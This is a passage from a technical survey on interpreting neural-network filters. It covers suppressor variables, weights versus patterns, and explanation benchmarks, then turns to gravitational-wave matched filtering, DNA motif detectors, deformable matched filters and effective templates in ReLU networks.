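*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) considers the extreme case, in which identical noise enters both inputs. The filter (1, −1) then removes the noise entirely. If the signal moved from the first input to the second, the best filter would be (−1, 1), the same filter with its sign reversed. But if the noise entered the second input at half strength, the best filter would become (1, −2), although the signal had not changed. In this example, the direction of the weights depends on the noise and hardly at all on the signal.

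Suppressors are probably common in real data. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can diagnose the disease better by subtracting an age-specific baseline, which requires a weight on age. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) suggest in *EXACT* that background pixels in photographs may show how bright the light is, and that a network could use them to correct the brightness of the object.

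A suppressor is unrelated to the label in the training data, unlike a spuriously correlated feature such as a watermark that appears mostly on images of one class. Both can have large weights, so the weights don't show which of the two someone has found. In either case, the network may fail if the relationship it relies on changes.

### Patterns in deep networks

Kindermans and colleagues tried to extend the idea to deep networks by computing a pattern for every unit, using the values it receives from the layer below. ReLU complicates this, because the weights before it need to cancel noise only in inputs that give a positive output. They therefore estimated one pattern from those inputs and another from the rest.

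PatternNet works backwards from a chosen output to the pixels, as in computing a gradient, but uses each unit's pattern for positive outputs in place of its weights. This estimates the part of the image that the network detected. PatternAttribution multiplies the weights and the pattern entry by entry to estimate how much each part of the detected signal contributes to the output. In the two-input example this gives (1, −0.8) × (1, 0) = (1, 0), so the second input, the suppressor, gets no credit. If the pattern were estimated on data with uncorrelated noise, the same filter would give (0.76, 0.24), and the second input would get about a quarter of the credit.

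One experiment tested whether weights and patterns differ in VGG-16, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. For each unit, the signal in its input was estimated and subtracted, and a linear model then tried to predict the unit's output from what was left. The better the estimate, the less accurate this prediction should be. In the first layer, estimates based on the weights removed some of the information, which suggests that those filters resemble their patterns. In higher layers, they did little better than estimates based on random directions. Estimates based on patterns did much better than those based on weights in every layer.

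The good result for the patterns is partly built in, because the formula for the pattern comes from minimising this same leftover correlation. However, the patterns were fitted on half of the training images and scored on separate validation images, so they generalised at least to new photographs of the same kind. The poor result for the weights is not built in, and it is direct evidence against reading the weights of VGG-16's deeper layers as templates, at least for the inputs those layers receive on ImageNet.

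In another test, Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into 9 × 9 pixel patches and replaced them with their average colour, starting with the patches that a method scored highest. The network's confidence fell fastest when PatternAttribution supplied the scores. A simpler version with one pattern per unit had done well on individual convolutional units, but here it did worse than scores based on the weights. Good patterns for single units therefore do not guarantee a good explanation of the whole network.

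### A benchmark with a known answer

With photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels contain the signal. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using generated images of 8 × 8 pixels. The class signal consisted of two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners. A disturbance unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right corners, and correlated noise was added to the whole image. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the class, but a classifier could use it to remove the disturbance from the upper left.

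They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, trained linear classifiers on them, and applied more than a dozen explanation methods. The classifiers were almost perfect at the strongest signal, but many of the methods, and the weights, still gave substantial importance to the upper right corner. Some methods gave it much more importance than they gave the lower left corner, which contained only signal. One of these was permutation importance, which shuffles one pixel's values across images and measures the loss of accuracy.

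Wilming and colleagues scored each method by how reliably it ranked signal pixels above the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Permutation importance and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, stayed near 0.6. The linear pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1 when the signal was strong.

This result depends on how the benchmark defines a correct explanation. It treats a pixel as important only if it is statistically related to the class. The pattern measures almost the same thing, so it was likely to score best. A method that marks the upper right corner as important scores lower, even though the classifier could not reach its accuracy without that corner. Wilming and colleagues also found that the PatternNet and PatternAttribution maps for a single image closely matched each method's average map and barely resembled the image. This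 is not a problem for a linear classifier with a fixed signal, but it suggests that the maps depend more on the training data as a whole than on the image they are supposed to explain.

### Non-linear models

A nonlinear network may need different weights for each input, so one pattern for the whole dataset is not enough. PatternLocal (Gjølbye et al., 2025) first fits a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. It then computes that model's pattern from training examples, giving more weight to those near the input.

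They illustrate this with three inputs, $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and a suppressor, $x_3 = d$. The label depends on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign. An ideal classifier computes $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$, which equals $s_1 s_2$. Near a point where $s_1 = 2$ and $s_2 = 1$, its local weights are proportional to (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor has as much weight as the first input. Multiplying these weights by the covariance of the data gives (1, 2, 0), where the suppressor's entry is zero.

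That calculation uses the covariance of the whole dataset. Within a very small neighbourhood, the inputs vary almost independently, and the pattern is again (1, 2, 1). The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to preserve the correlations in the noise, but narrow enough for the linear model to fit.

Gjølbye and colleagues ran a larger test on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of images containing Tetris shapes. In one version, the background is smoothed noise. Clark and colleagues explain that smoothing makes pixels outside a shape correlate with pixels inside it, which makes the outside pixels suppressors. When the task was non-linear, PatternLocal generally located the shapes better than the other explanation methods. But when the shapes could move and rotate on a smoothed background, it did no better than two simple edge detectors that don't use the network, and sometimes did worse. The shapes'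 sharp outlines make them easy for an edge detector to find. On brain scans with artificial lesions, the edge detectors failed in the examples shown, and PatternLocal's maps appeared to match the lesions better than LIME's.

In the Tetris experiments, every method had its settings tuned to match the known answers on separate validation images. This makes the comparison fair, but nobody could tune a method this way on real data, where the answers are unknown. PatternLocal also needs representative training data around each input and assumes that images are roughly aligned. Gjølbye and colleagues expect the alignment assumption to hold for medical scans with standard views, but warn that it may fail for natural photographs.

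### Directions inside a network

The distinction between filter and pattern also applies to a network's internal activations. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) train networks not to rely on an unwanted concept, such as the background of a photograph. To do this, they need the direction in which the activations change when the concept changes.

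One candidate for a concept's direction is the weight vector of a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect the concept from the activations. Another is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. In the two-input example, the averages for $+s$ and $-s$ are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along the signal, while the best probe has weights (1, −0.8). Fel and colleagues point out that a probe's weights may point in a different direction because that direction detects the concept more accurately. The difference of averages is the better estimate of how the activations change with the concept, if nothing else differs between the two groups.

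They compared the difference of averages with probes on pictures of birds against land and water backgrounds, and it worked better for their purpose than the probes they tested. They estimated this difference from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, so the birds themselves could not account for it. The evidence is indirect because they measured how well the training worked, not how accurate the direction was. They also used a transformer, not a convolutional network.

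### What the network uses and what it detects

Suppressors are arguably a problem for patterns rather than weights, because the network does use the suppressor. If the second input in the example rises by 1 while the first stays the same, the output falls by 0.8 on any dataset. The pattern (1, 0) does not show this. A developer who deleted the second input because its pattern was zero would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.78 to 1. In their theoretical paper, Wilming and colleagues show that tests based on removing inputs assign importance to the suppressor whenever the noise is correlated. That result is correct if the goal is to find out which inputs the network depends on.

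Haufe and colleagues reply that the word "uses" is ambiguous. Suppose the inputs are $x_1 = y - x_2$ and $x_2$, where $y$ is the target and $x_2$ is independent of it. The filter (1, 1) adds the inputs and recovers $y$ exactly. If something in the world changes $x_2$, $x_1$ changes with it and the output stays the same. But if a faulty sensor changes only the recorded value of $x_2$, the output changes by the same amount. So whether the network uses $x_2$ depends partly on how $x_2$ changes.

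Both readings are correct, but they answer different questions. The weights show what will change the output, and the pattern shows what the filter detects in a particular dataset. Haufe and colleagues note that different people need different answers. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs has to know about suppressors. A regulator who finds that a hiring model has a weight on sex needs to know more than the weight, because the model might be using sex to predict performance or removing its influence from another input.

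Under a distribution shift, it is usually more urgent to know what will change the output, because a shift can break the relationship between a suppressor and the noise it cancels. The pattern from the training data doesn't show that the signal-to-noise ratio could fall to 0.34, because it would be (1, 0) whether or not the correlation was about to change. The weights show that the filter depends on the second input, but we can't use them to predict the effect without the covariance of the new noise.

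Someone with unlabelled data from the new source could recompute the pattern there and compare it with the old one. In the example, the entry for the second input would change from 0 to −0.30 or −0.41, which would show that something was wrong. But they would need labels for some of the new data to tell whether noise was leaking into the output or the signal itself had spread to the second input.

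## Detectors whose true template is known or built in

In a few fields, unlike in recognizing dogs or wheels, we know the right template in advance. Physicists can compute the signal from two merging black holes, and biologists have measured many of the short DNA sequences that proteins bind to. In these fields we can compare a trained filter with the template we expect it to contain. Some researchers also build the template, or at least its form, into the detector.

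### Searching for gravitational waves with templates

Gravitational waves slightly stretch and squeeze space as they pass, and the two LIGO detectors in the United States record this as a time series. Two black holes that spiral into each other produce a chirp, a wave that rises in frequency and strength until they merge. The standard search compares the data $s$ with a computed chirp $h$ using

$$\rho = \frac{(s\,|\,h)}{\sqrt{(h\,|\,h)}}, \qquad (s\,|\,h) = 4\,\mathrm{Re}\int_0^\infty \frac{\tilde s(f)\,\tilde h^*(f)}{S(f)}\,df,$$

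where the tildes mark Fourier transforms and $S(f)$ is the noise power at frequency $f$. Dividing by $S(f)$ gives noisy frequencies less weight, and it plays the same part as the factor $R^{-1}$ in the best filter for correlated noise. Many searches first whiten the data, which means rescaling them so that the noise is equally strong at every frequency. The best filter is then an ordinary copy of the whitened chirp.

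A chirp's shape depends on the black holes' masses, which nobody knows beforehand, so the search needs a bank of templates. *Matching matched filtering with deep networks for gravitational-wave astronomy* (Gabbard, Williams and colleagues, 2017) used 8,056 templates to cover black holes of 5 to 95 solar masses with a mismatch of at most 3%. The search keeps the highest $\rho$ over all templates and arrival times.

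Keeping only the highest template output discards some evidence, even in white Gaussian noise. *Generalized Approach to Matched Filtering using Neural Networks* (Yan, Avagyan and colleagues, 2021) considers two possible signals, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If they are equally likely and the noise has variance 1, the evidence that either is present grows with $e^{x_1} + e^{x_2}$. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −3) both have a highest template output of 1, but the sum is 5.4 for the first and 2.8 for the second. A network that combines the two outputs can therefore detect signals better than the standard search using the same templates.

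### Equal sensitivity with much shorter filters

Gabbard and colleagues trained a convolutional network to tell simulated chirps in Gaussian noise from noise alone. Each input was one second of whitened data (8,192 samples). At the false-alarm probabilities they tested, the network found nearly the same share of signals as the bank of 8,056 templates. It did slightly better than the bank on weak signals at high false-alarm probabilities, and slightly worse on strong signals at low ones.

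The network's first layer has eight filters, each 64 samples long. Each covers less than a hundredth of a second, which is long enough for one cycle of a 128 Hz wave but too short for a chirp that sweeps through many cycles. None of them can be a copy of a template from the bank, so the network must build the longer shapes in its later layers.

Attempts to find out what such filters detect have had modest results. *Gravitational-Wave Searches for Cosmic String Cusps in Einstein Telescope Data* (2023) states that its network's filters are not those of matched filtering. The researchers tried to link the activation of particular filters to characteristics of the input, but found that "only isolated observations can be made". *Learning and Interpreting Gravitational-Wave Features from CNNs with a Random Forest Approach* (2025) plots two output channels from each convolutional layer for a clean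 waveform, a noisy signal, pure noise and a glitch (a burst of instrumental noise). The features from the clean waveform and the noisy signal matched closely, which the researchers took as a sign that the network captures the signal. However, four inputs are too few to show that these channels respond only to chirps.

An earlier experiment, described in *Convolutional neural networks* (2019), tested that stronger claim by starting from pure noise and adjusting the input, with the weights fixed, until a trained detector reported a signal. If the detector responded only to gravitational waves, the total change to the input should look like one. The researchers could still trigger the detector under each of three constraints, including one that kept the input's amplitude small. The paper presents the experiment as a reason for caution in interpreting such detectors.

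### A network that starts as a template bank

Yan and colleagues took the opposite approach and wrote the template search as a network. If each row of the weight matrix is one template and every bias is zero, then

$$\max_i \,(s_i \cdot x)$$

is the output of a single layer followed by max-pooling. They also built a deeper version that takes the maximum with ReLUs, since $\max(a, b) = b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$. Before training, both networks give exactly the same outputs as the template bank.

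The deeper version can represent decision rules that a template bank can't. The inputs that a bank classifies as noise always form a convex set, meaning that any point on the straight line between two of them is also classified as noise. Yan and colleagues prove that the best decision rule also has a convex noise region when the noise is white and Gaussian. In other noise, that region often isn't convex, and then no number of templates can reproduce the rule.

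Both networks were trained on about 385 hours of real LIGO noise with added synthetic chirps from black holes of 40 to 50 solar masses. The performance of ordinary matched filtering levelled off at about 1,000 templates. The networks started with 1,000 templates, and after training they missed fewer signals than a bank of 10,000 templates at false-positive rates above 0.005%. The deeper network did slightly better than the shallow one.

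The shallow network is more informative for reading filters. After training, it is still a bank of templates, each now with a bias, so it must have improved through changes to the templates and biases. Departing from the computed waveforms therefore helped in real noise. Yan and colleagues say that the trained weights have low-rank and sparse structure, but this doesn't show how far the weights moved or whether they still look like chirps.

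The test has two limitations. The training and test segments came from the same 25 days of recording, so the noise was familiar. Also, at a false-alarm rate of 0.005%, a search that examines a new segment every 0.3 seconds would produce more than 400 false alarms a month, while observatories want about one or fewer.

### Real detector noise

*MLGWSC-1* (Schäfer, Zelenka and colleagues, 2022), the first machine-learning mock data challenge, compared searches at these low rates. It gave six groups the same simulated signals in a month of simulated Gaussian noise and in a month of real noise. Four of the entries were machine-learning searches. The table gives the sensitive distance in megaparsecs, a measure of how far away a search can detect mergers, at one false alarm a month.

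| Search | Simulated noise | Real noise |
|---|---|---|
| PyCBC (template bank) | 1,577 | 1,544 |
| cWB (looks for excess power, no templates) | 1,252 | 1,229 |
| Virgo-AUTh (54-layer convolutional network) | 1,241 | 1,092 |
| TPI FSU Jena (plainer convolutional network) | 1,488 | 0 |
| MFCNN (neural network) | 356 | 650 |
| CNN-Coinc (convolutional network) | 402 | 0 |

The signals in these two datasets came from the same distribution, so most of the difference comes from the noise. At this false-alarm rate, the Jena network performed nearly as well as the template bank in simulated noise but detected nothing in real noise. Even at 100 false alarms a month, its distance fell from 1,728 in simulated noise to 258 in real noise.

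The Jena group trained its network on real noise, so the network's failure on real noise was not a failure under distribution shift. It did well on simulated data. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that its architecture was too simple to represent glitches, which the deeper Virgo-AUTh network handled better. The Virgo-AUTh group did test a distribution shift. A network trained on one simulated dataset worked well on the other simulated datasets but less well on real noise, while a network trained on real noise worked well on all of them.

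Knowing the right template doesn't solve the problem of glitches either. Nagarajan and Messenger (2025) point out in *Identifying and Mitigating Machine Learning Biases for the Gravitational Wave Detection Problem* that a glitch can give some templates a high signal-to-noise ratio. Template searches therefore check whether the waveform is consistent with a merger and whether both detectors recorded it at nearly the same time. PyCBC's stable performance in the table depends on these checks as well as on its templates, so someone who knew only the templates would predict many more false detections than it makes.

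### Biases in what the networks learn

A template bank covers every combination of masses its designers choose, but a trained network may neglect combinations that are rare or difficult. Nagarajan and Messenger identify eleven sources of such bias, including the length of the input. The review *Applications of machine learning in gravitational wave research with current interferometric detectors* (2024) notes that two searches trained on inputs only one second long, although some signals in the challenge lasted about 12 seconds. If a network receives only the end of a long chirp, none of its units can learn the beginning.

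Longer inputs alone would not be enough, because when both masses are drawn uniformly from 7 to 50 solar masses, only 4.6% of signals last more than four seconds and 0.22% more than eight. Schäfer and colleagues found a related effect in the Jena network, which favoured signals in the mass range that made up about half of its training set.

The challenge's measure of success can hide this bias because it weights each detection in proportion to the 5/2 power of its chirp mass, the combination of the two masses that sets how fast the frequency rises. A signal with half the chirp mass of another counts 18% as much. A network that misses light, long signals can therefore reach a greater sensitive distance than a template bank while finding fewer signals.

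Nagarajan and Messenger designed a search, Sage, to counter these biases. At one false alarm a month in the challenge's real noise, Sage found about 11.2% more signals than PyCBC's entry and 48.3% more than the best previous learned search. Training on a wide range of noise spectra, including some unlike those in the test month, greatly improved detection. Including real glitches in the training data also made the network more confident in separating signals from noise. However, Nagarajan and Messenger tuned the method using what they knew about the test data, including the distribution of signals, so the comparison doesn't show how Sage would handle an unfamiliar population of black holes.

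### Motifs in DNA

Proteins that switch genes on and off bind to short stretches of DNA called motifs. To search for them, a network receives a sequence as four channels, one for each of the bases A, C, G and T, with a 1 in the channel of the base present and 0 in the others. A filter's output at each position is then the sum of one weight per base. If base $b$ occurs with probability $p_m(b)$ at position $m$ of real binding sites and $q(b)$ elsewhere, the ideal weights are

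$$w_m(b) = \log \frac{p_m(b)}{q(b)}.$$

If positions are independent, the output with these weights is the log-likelihood ratio between a binding site and ordinary DNA. A base found in 70% of sites and 25% of other DNA gets a weight of 1.03, while one found in 10% of sites and 25% of other DNA gets −0.92.

To turn a trained filter into a motif, researchers commonly run it over many sequences, collect the stretches that make it respond strongly, line them up and count the bases at each position. They can then look for the result in a database of known motifs. This method gives the filter's pattern, in the previous section's sense, rather than its weights, so the motif depends on the sequences as well as the filter.

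In *Representation Learning of Genomic Sequence Motifs with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) planted known motifs in artificial sequences and varied the size of the network's pooling windows. First-layer filters tended to learn whole motifs when the windows were large, and fragments, which later layers joined together, when the windows were small. The same was true of networks trained on real sequences.

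This happens because pooling discards positions. Suppose the motif is TGACTCA and two filters detect TGAC and TCA. If the pooling window covers two positions, its output preserves roughly where each fragment was, so the next layer can detect whether they are side by side. If the window covers 50 positions, the output shows only that both fragments occurred somewhere inside it. In random DNA, a stretch of 50 bases contains both fragments about 9% of the time but the whole motif only about 0.3% of the time. Detecting the fragments is then a poor substitute for detecting the motif, and training favours a filter that detects all seven bases. The true motif is the same in both networks, so whether a filter resembles it depends on how well the later layers can assemble the motif from fragments.

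### Matched filters that can bend

In a communication link the receiver knows the shape of the transmitted pulse, but the hardware distorts it on the way. Haigh (2026), in *Explainable deformable matched filtering reveals measurable departures from classical receiver theory*, keeps the classical matched filter and lets a small neural network change its shape within a limited family. The filter in use is

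$$h = h_0 + \Delta h,$$

where $h_0$ is the classical filter and $\Delta h$ the learned correction. The network receives only summary measurements of the received signal and sets the correction, while the signal itself passes through the filter alone. Anyone can therefore read the correction directly as a departure from the known template.

Haigh tested the correction on a link that sends data through the air as light, using ten signal formats under normal, bandwidth-limited, non-linear and combined distortions. Across 1,600 conditions, the correction reduced the error-vector magnitude, the distance between received and ideal symbols, by a median of 18.1%, with reductions ranging from 0.9% to 82.6%. The median reduction was largest under limited bandwidth, at 30.8%, compared with 16.3% under normal operation.

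The shape of the correction also made physical sense. As the available bandwidth shrank, the filter increasingly reduced low frequencies, and it did not restore high frequencies that the link had nearly removed. The low-frequency correction was about 4.6 decibels for a format called duobinary, but only about 0.5 for its modified version, which avoids the low frequencies that the link carries poorly. The size of the correction only roughly predicted the improvement. The rank correlation between them was 0.425, and some duobinary signals had large corrections but modest gains.

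Haigh (2026), in *Learning to deform the matched filter*, also tested the idea on pulse shapes and distortions not used in development. The adaptive filter generally beat the fixed matched filter, but it kept adapting during the test, so this doesn't show that one set of weights transfers. The evidence for that comes from a correction to the transmitted pulse, which Haigh froze after development. It reduced the error in all 144 new evaluations, by an average of 16 to 17% for each pulse shape.

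In a separate comparison, the fixed matched filter had an average error of 29.7%. Adaptive filters controlled by two kinds of neural network reduced this to 20.6% and 20.8%, and a simple linear controller reduced it to 17.7%. The neural networks did better in some other conditions, so much of the benefit seems to come from adapting within a limited family of filters rather than from any particular learning method. In a 24-hour run, the limited filters returned to their original performance after severe distortion, while a conventional adaptive filter accumulated harmful changes.

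### Filters forced to be exact templates

Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, removed the ambiguity from the filters altogether. Their network detects students who "game" a mathematics tutoring program, for example by guessing answers or extracting hints. Each input is a sequence of five actions, described by features that are either present or absent. During training, a penalty on $|w^2 - w|$ pushes every weight towards 0 or 1. The final layer then computes

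$$\frac{\sum_j w_j x_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

for each filter and reports gaming only if some filter reaches almost exactly 1. A filter that requires five features scores 0.8 when four are present, and this doesn't count as a match.

A strong input can't get a high response from these filters without matching the template, as it could from the spike filter in the opening section, because the inputs are 0 or 1 and no filter can exceed 1. The network also has no biases or trained weights outside the templates. The explanation "this template was present" therefore predicts the network's decision on any sequence in this format, including sequences from a different school.

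Pinto and Paquette measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement with a human's labels and 1 for perfect agreement. Their final network had 132 filters and scored 0.541 on its training data and 0.319 on held-out sequences. On the held-out data, 13 templates written with a human expert had scored 0.330, and an earlier machine-learning model 0.218. The best previous model, which combined several classifiers using features based on the expert's analysis, had scored 0.376, 0.057 more than the network with exact templates. None of these comparisons is with an otherwise identical network without the constraints, so they don't measure how much the constraints themselves affected accuracy.

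The network learned none of the expert's templates. Its filters required 12 features on average, compared with about five for the expert's templates, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more cases. Pinto and Paquette tested the filters on held-out sequences from the same tutoring program. The difference between the filters and the templates matters if the program changes, because an earlier study found that the expert's templates worked better than a machine-learning model in other learning environments.

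### When a filter matches the known template

A filter can match a whole template only if it is long enough to hold it, and the first-layer filters in Gabbard and colleagues' network are too short. A long enough filter may still learn only part of the template if later layers can assemble the whole from fragments. The DNA experiments suggest that large pooling windows help filters learn whole templates by making that assembly harder. A filter initialized to the template matches it at first, but training can change the filter unless a limit such as Haigh's keeps it close to the template.

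Whether a trained filter should match its template depends on the noise. For one known signal in white noise, or in Gaussian noise after accurate whitening, the template is the best filter, so training cannot improve on it. In LIGO's real noise and on Haigh's distorted link, filters that moved away from the template worked better. A trained filter that still equals its textbook template under such conditions may not have been trained enough.

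## Deeper layers: templates that change with the input

We can't compare a deep unit's weights directly with the input, but we can calculate the weights that the whole network effectively applies to the pixels of one image. These weights are the effective template for that image, and another image may have a different one. The calculation is exact for networks built from convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling.

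### One template for each region of inputs

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, prove that such a network computes

$$f(x) = A[x]\,x + B[x],$$

where the matrix $A[x]$ and the vector $B[x]$ depend on the input. Each row of $A[x]$ is the template for one class. The score for that class is the inner product of the row with the input, plus the matching entry of $B[x]$.

This works because ReLU and max-pooling are linear once we know which values they let through. ReLU multiplies each value by 1 if it is positive and by 0 otherwise, so for a given input it is a diagonal matrix $D[x]$ of ones and zeros. Max-pooling copies one value from each window, so it is a matrix $P[x]$ with a single 1 in each row. A convolution is a fixed matrix $C$ whose rows contain the filter at successive positions. With $L$ such layers and final weights $W$,

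$$A[x] = W\,\big(P_L[x]\,D_L[x]\,C_L\big)\cdots\big(P_1[x]\,D_1[x]\,C_1\big).$$

Take the signal from the opening section, (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2), with the filter (−1, 2, −1) and a bias of −1. ReLU lets through the second and fifth of the six outputs, and max-pooling in threes keeps both, giving 5 and 1. Suppose a final layer with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second pooled value from the first, for a score of 4. Then

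$$D[x] = \mathrm{diag}(0,1,0,0,1,0), \qquad P[x] = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying everything together subtracts the fifth row of $C$ from the second, which gives the template (0, −1, 2, −1, 1, −2, 1, 0). This template contains the spike filter at the spike and an inverted copy at the edge of the plateau. The biases cancel, and the inner product with the signal is 4, as it should be. The table shows the results of applying this template to two altered signals.

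| Input | Its own effective template | Score from the original template | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signal | (0, −1, 2, −1, 1, −2, 1, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Spike moved one place right | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0, −2, 1, 0) | −5 | 4 |
| All values doubled | (0, −1, 2, −1, 1, −2, 1, 0) | 8 | 8 |

Inputs share a template if they switch on the same ReLUs and max-pooling picks the same positions. Such inputs form a region, and a single layer of $D$ ReLUs can divide its inputs into up to $2^D$ regions. The result also holds for residual networks, where a skip connection adds a second matrix to each factor of the product. It holds only approximately for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

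The template is the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, so in practice people compute it with standard software instead of multiplying out the matrices. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, point out that a small change in the input can abruptly remove or restore whole parts of the template, since each ReLU either passes a value or blocks it. They replace the ones and zeros in the gradient calculation with intermediate values, which approximate an average over nearby inputs. The softened template is meant to be more stable, but its inner product with the input no longer exactly equals the network's score.

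Balestriero and Baraniuk describe the rows of $A[x]$ as a bank of matched filters. Such a bank is the best classifier under white Gaussian noise, but they acknowledge that this noise model is too simple for most real problems. Like a linear filter, an effective template is a set of weights, not a pattern, so it can have large values on suppressors.

### What the templates leave out

A picture of the template omits $B[x]$, which collects the biases of every layer. Balestriero and Baraniuk measured the effect of leaving it out on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained with biases and batch normalization, which recentres and rescales each layer's values, classified 80.6% of test images correctly. When they removed $B[x]$ and classified with the templates alone, accuracy fell to 34.6%. On handwritten digits, the same change lowered accuracy from 99.5% to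 81.9%.

A network trained without biases or batch normalization reached 76.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With no biases, the network's output is by definition the inner products of its templates with the input, so the two would agree perfectly for any weights. Balestriero and Baraniuk nevertheless take the agreement as confirmation of the matched-filter interpretation. The accuracy result does show that a network can do fairly well without biases.

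They also derive the best templates for an idealised network that could assign any templates to any training image, subject to a limit on their total size. The best template for the correct class is a positive multiple of the image itself, and the templates for the other classes are negative multiples of it. With ten classes, the correct template is nine times as long as each of the others. It is literally a template of that one image, so it doesn't show what images in the class have in common or how the network treats any other image. Real networks only approach this ideal. On digits, the templates for correct and incorrect classes were closer to pointing in opposite directions in a large network than in a small one.

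### A template with the wrong sign

A template can be exact on all the training data and wrong elsewhere. Consider the unit

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

If $x_1$ is greater than $x_2$ in every training input, the second ReLU always gives 0 and the unit behaves like the fixed template (1, −1). At the test input (1, 3), this template gives −2, but the first ReLU gives 0 and the second gives 2, so the network's output is 2 and the effective template is now (−1, 1).

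Someone who read all the weights, not just the template, would find the second ReLU. But training can't correct its weights, because the gradient for a ReLU that is off on every training input is zero. The training data can't be used to check them either, because a unit with only the first ReLU would give the same outputs on all the training data but output 0 at (1, 3).

The error is small near the border between the regions because the network's output is continuous, so the formulas on the two sides agree at the border. At (1, 1.1), the old template predicts −0.1 and the network gives 0.1. Switching a single ReLU also changes $A[x]$ only by adding or removing one product of the weights that lead into that ReLU and the weights that lead out of it.

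The example shows that the training record can't guarantee that a template will hold for new inputs, but it doesn't show that real shifts break templates. A new input with $x_1$ greater than $x_2$ keeps the template (1, −1) however unusual it is in other ways. The doubled signal in the table also stays in its original region, and its template still predicts the score exactly. However, the rule "a response above 2 means a spike" fails there. Moving the spike changes the template without changing the score. A change of region and the failure of a description can therefore each happen without the other.

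An input can also stay in one region and still produce an output that isn't sensible. At (1000, 1) the unit outputs 999, and the formula has no upper limit. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023) cites a 2019 result that ReLU networks can produce arbitrarily high activations for inputs far from the training data.

### Activation patterns on unfamiliar images

In a large network, almost every new image falls in a new region, even if it comes from the same source as the training set. AlexNet's first layer applies each of its 96 filters at thousands of positions, so it has hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. Two photographs of the same dog will almost certainly activate different sets of them. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (2021) uses the pattern of active ReLUs as an index for inputs. To learn about a distribution shift, we need to know how much the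 templates change, but the available measurements are indirect.

One simple measure is the Hamming distance, which *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the number of ReLUs that are on for one input and off for the other. For the moved spike, it is two out of six ReLUs. The measure ignores the effect of each switch, so a ReLU whose output the next layer multiplies by zero counts as much as one that decides the class.

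The size of a region does seem to be related to errors. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes two studies from 2020 in which networks often classified inputs from large regions correctly and inputs from small regions incorrectly. These studies compared regions within one network's input space and did not compare familiar data with shifted data.

Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) come closest to a test on unfamiliar data in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*. For each channel of a convolutional layer, they record the share of positions where the channel is active and its lowest and highest values. They also record the values in the network's second-to-last layer. They group the training images of each class into clusters and note the range of every measurement within each cluster. A new image's score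 is the number of its measurements that fall outside the ranges of the closest-fitting cluster in the class the network predicts.

The method separated familiar from unfamiliar images well on standard benchmarks, so unfamiliar images tend to activate channels in unusual places or with unusual strength. But the score combines place and strength, and only activation in unusual places necessarily involves a change of template. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* also notes that research on this problem commonly concerns images whose classes are absent from the training set. A new camera or hospital might change the activation patterns less.

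### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

A unit can have a stable meaning even though its template changes. The example unit above always gives the distance between its two inputs, and this description correctly predicts 2 at (1, 3). But nobody could tell from the training data alone whether the unit computes the distance or the signed difference. They would have to test it on inputs of a kind that the training set lacks.

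Researchers ran tests like this on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by Olah and colleagues, proposed studying networks one unit at a time and reported that the units and their connections seemed understandable. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) then spent months on ten units in one of the network's early layers. They claimed that each unit detects curves of a particular orientation, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and has no important second function. No single template could do this, because a dark curve on a light background and a light curve on a dark background need opposite weights at the edge.

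Much of the work concerned a unit called 3b:379. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images, without knowing how strongly the unit had responded to each. Strong responses were almost always to curves. Weak responses were much more common and harder to classify. When the researchers weighted each response by its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

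Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of the rest to labelling errors. They visualised which units in the previous layer had caused the response, and many of the supposedly unrelated images then appeared to contain faint curves. They may be right, but this check uses the network's own activity to overrule the human label, so it is weaker evidence than the blind labelling.

The photographs also left open the possibility that the unit detects something that often accompanies curves, since many of the images that activated it most were clocks. The researchers therefore drew their own curves, varying the radius and orientation. These simple drawings look very different from the training photographs, yet some produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet images. Curves with the expected orientation and curvature produced the strongest responses, and filling or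 colouring the shapes made little difference. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc.

This is good evidence that the description holds outside the training distribution, at least for drawings. The description is less accurate about how strongly the unit responds, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could change the response by several standard deviations. The experiments tested only the unit, not the classifier, so they don't show that InceptionV1 would recognise a drawn clock.

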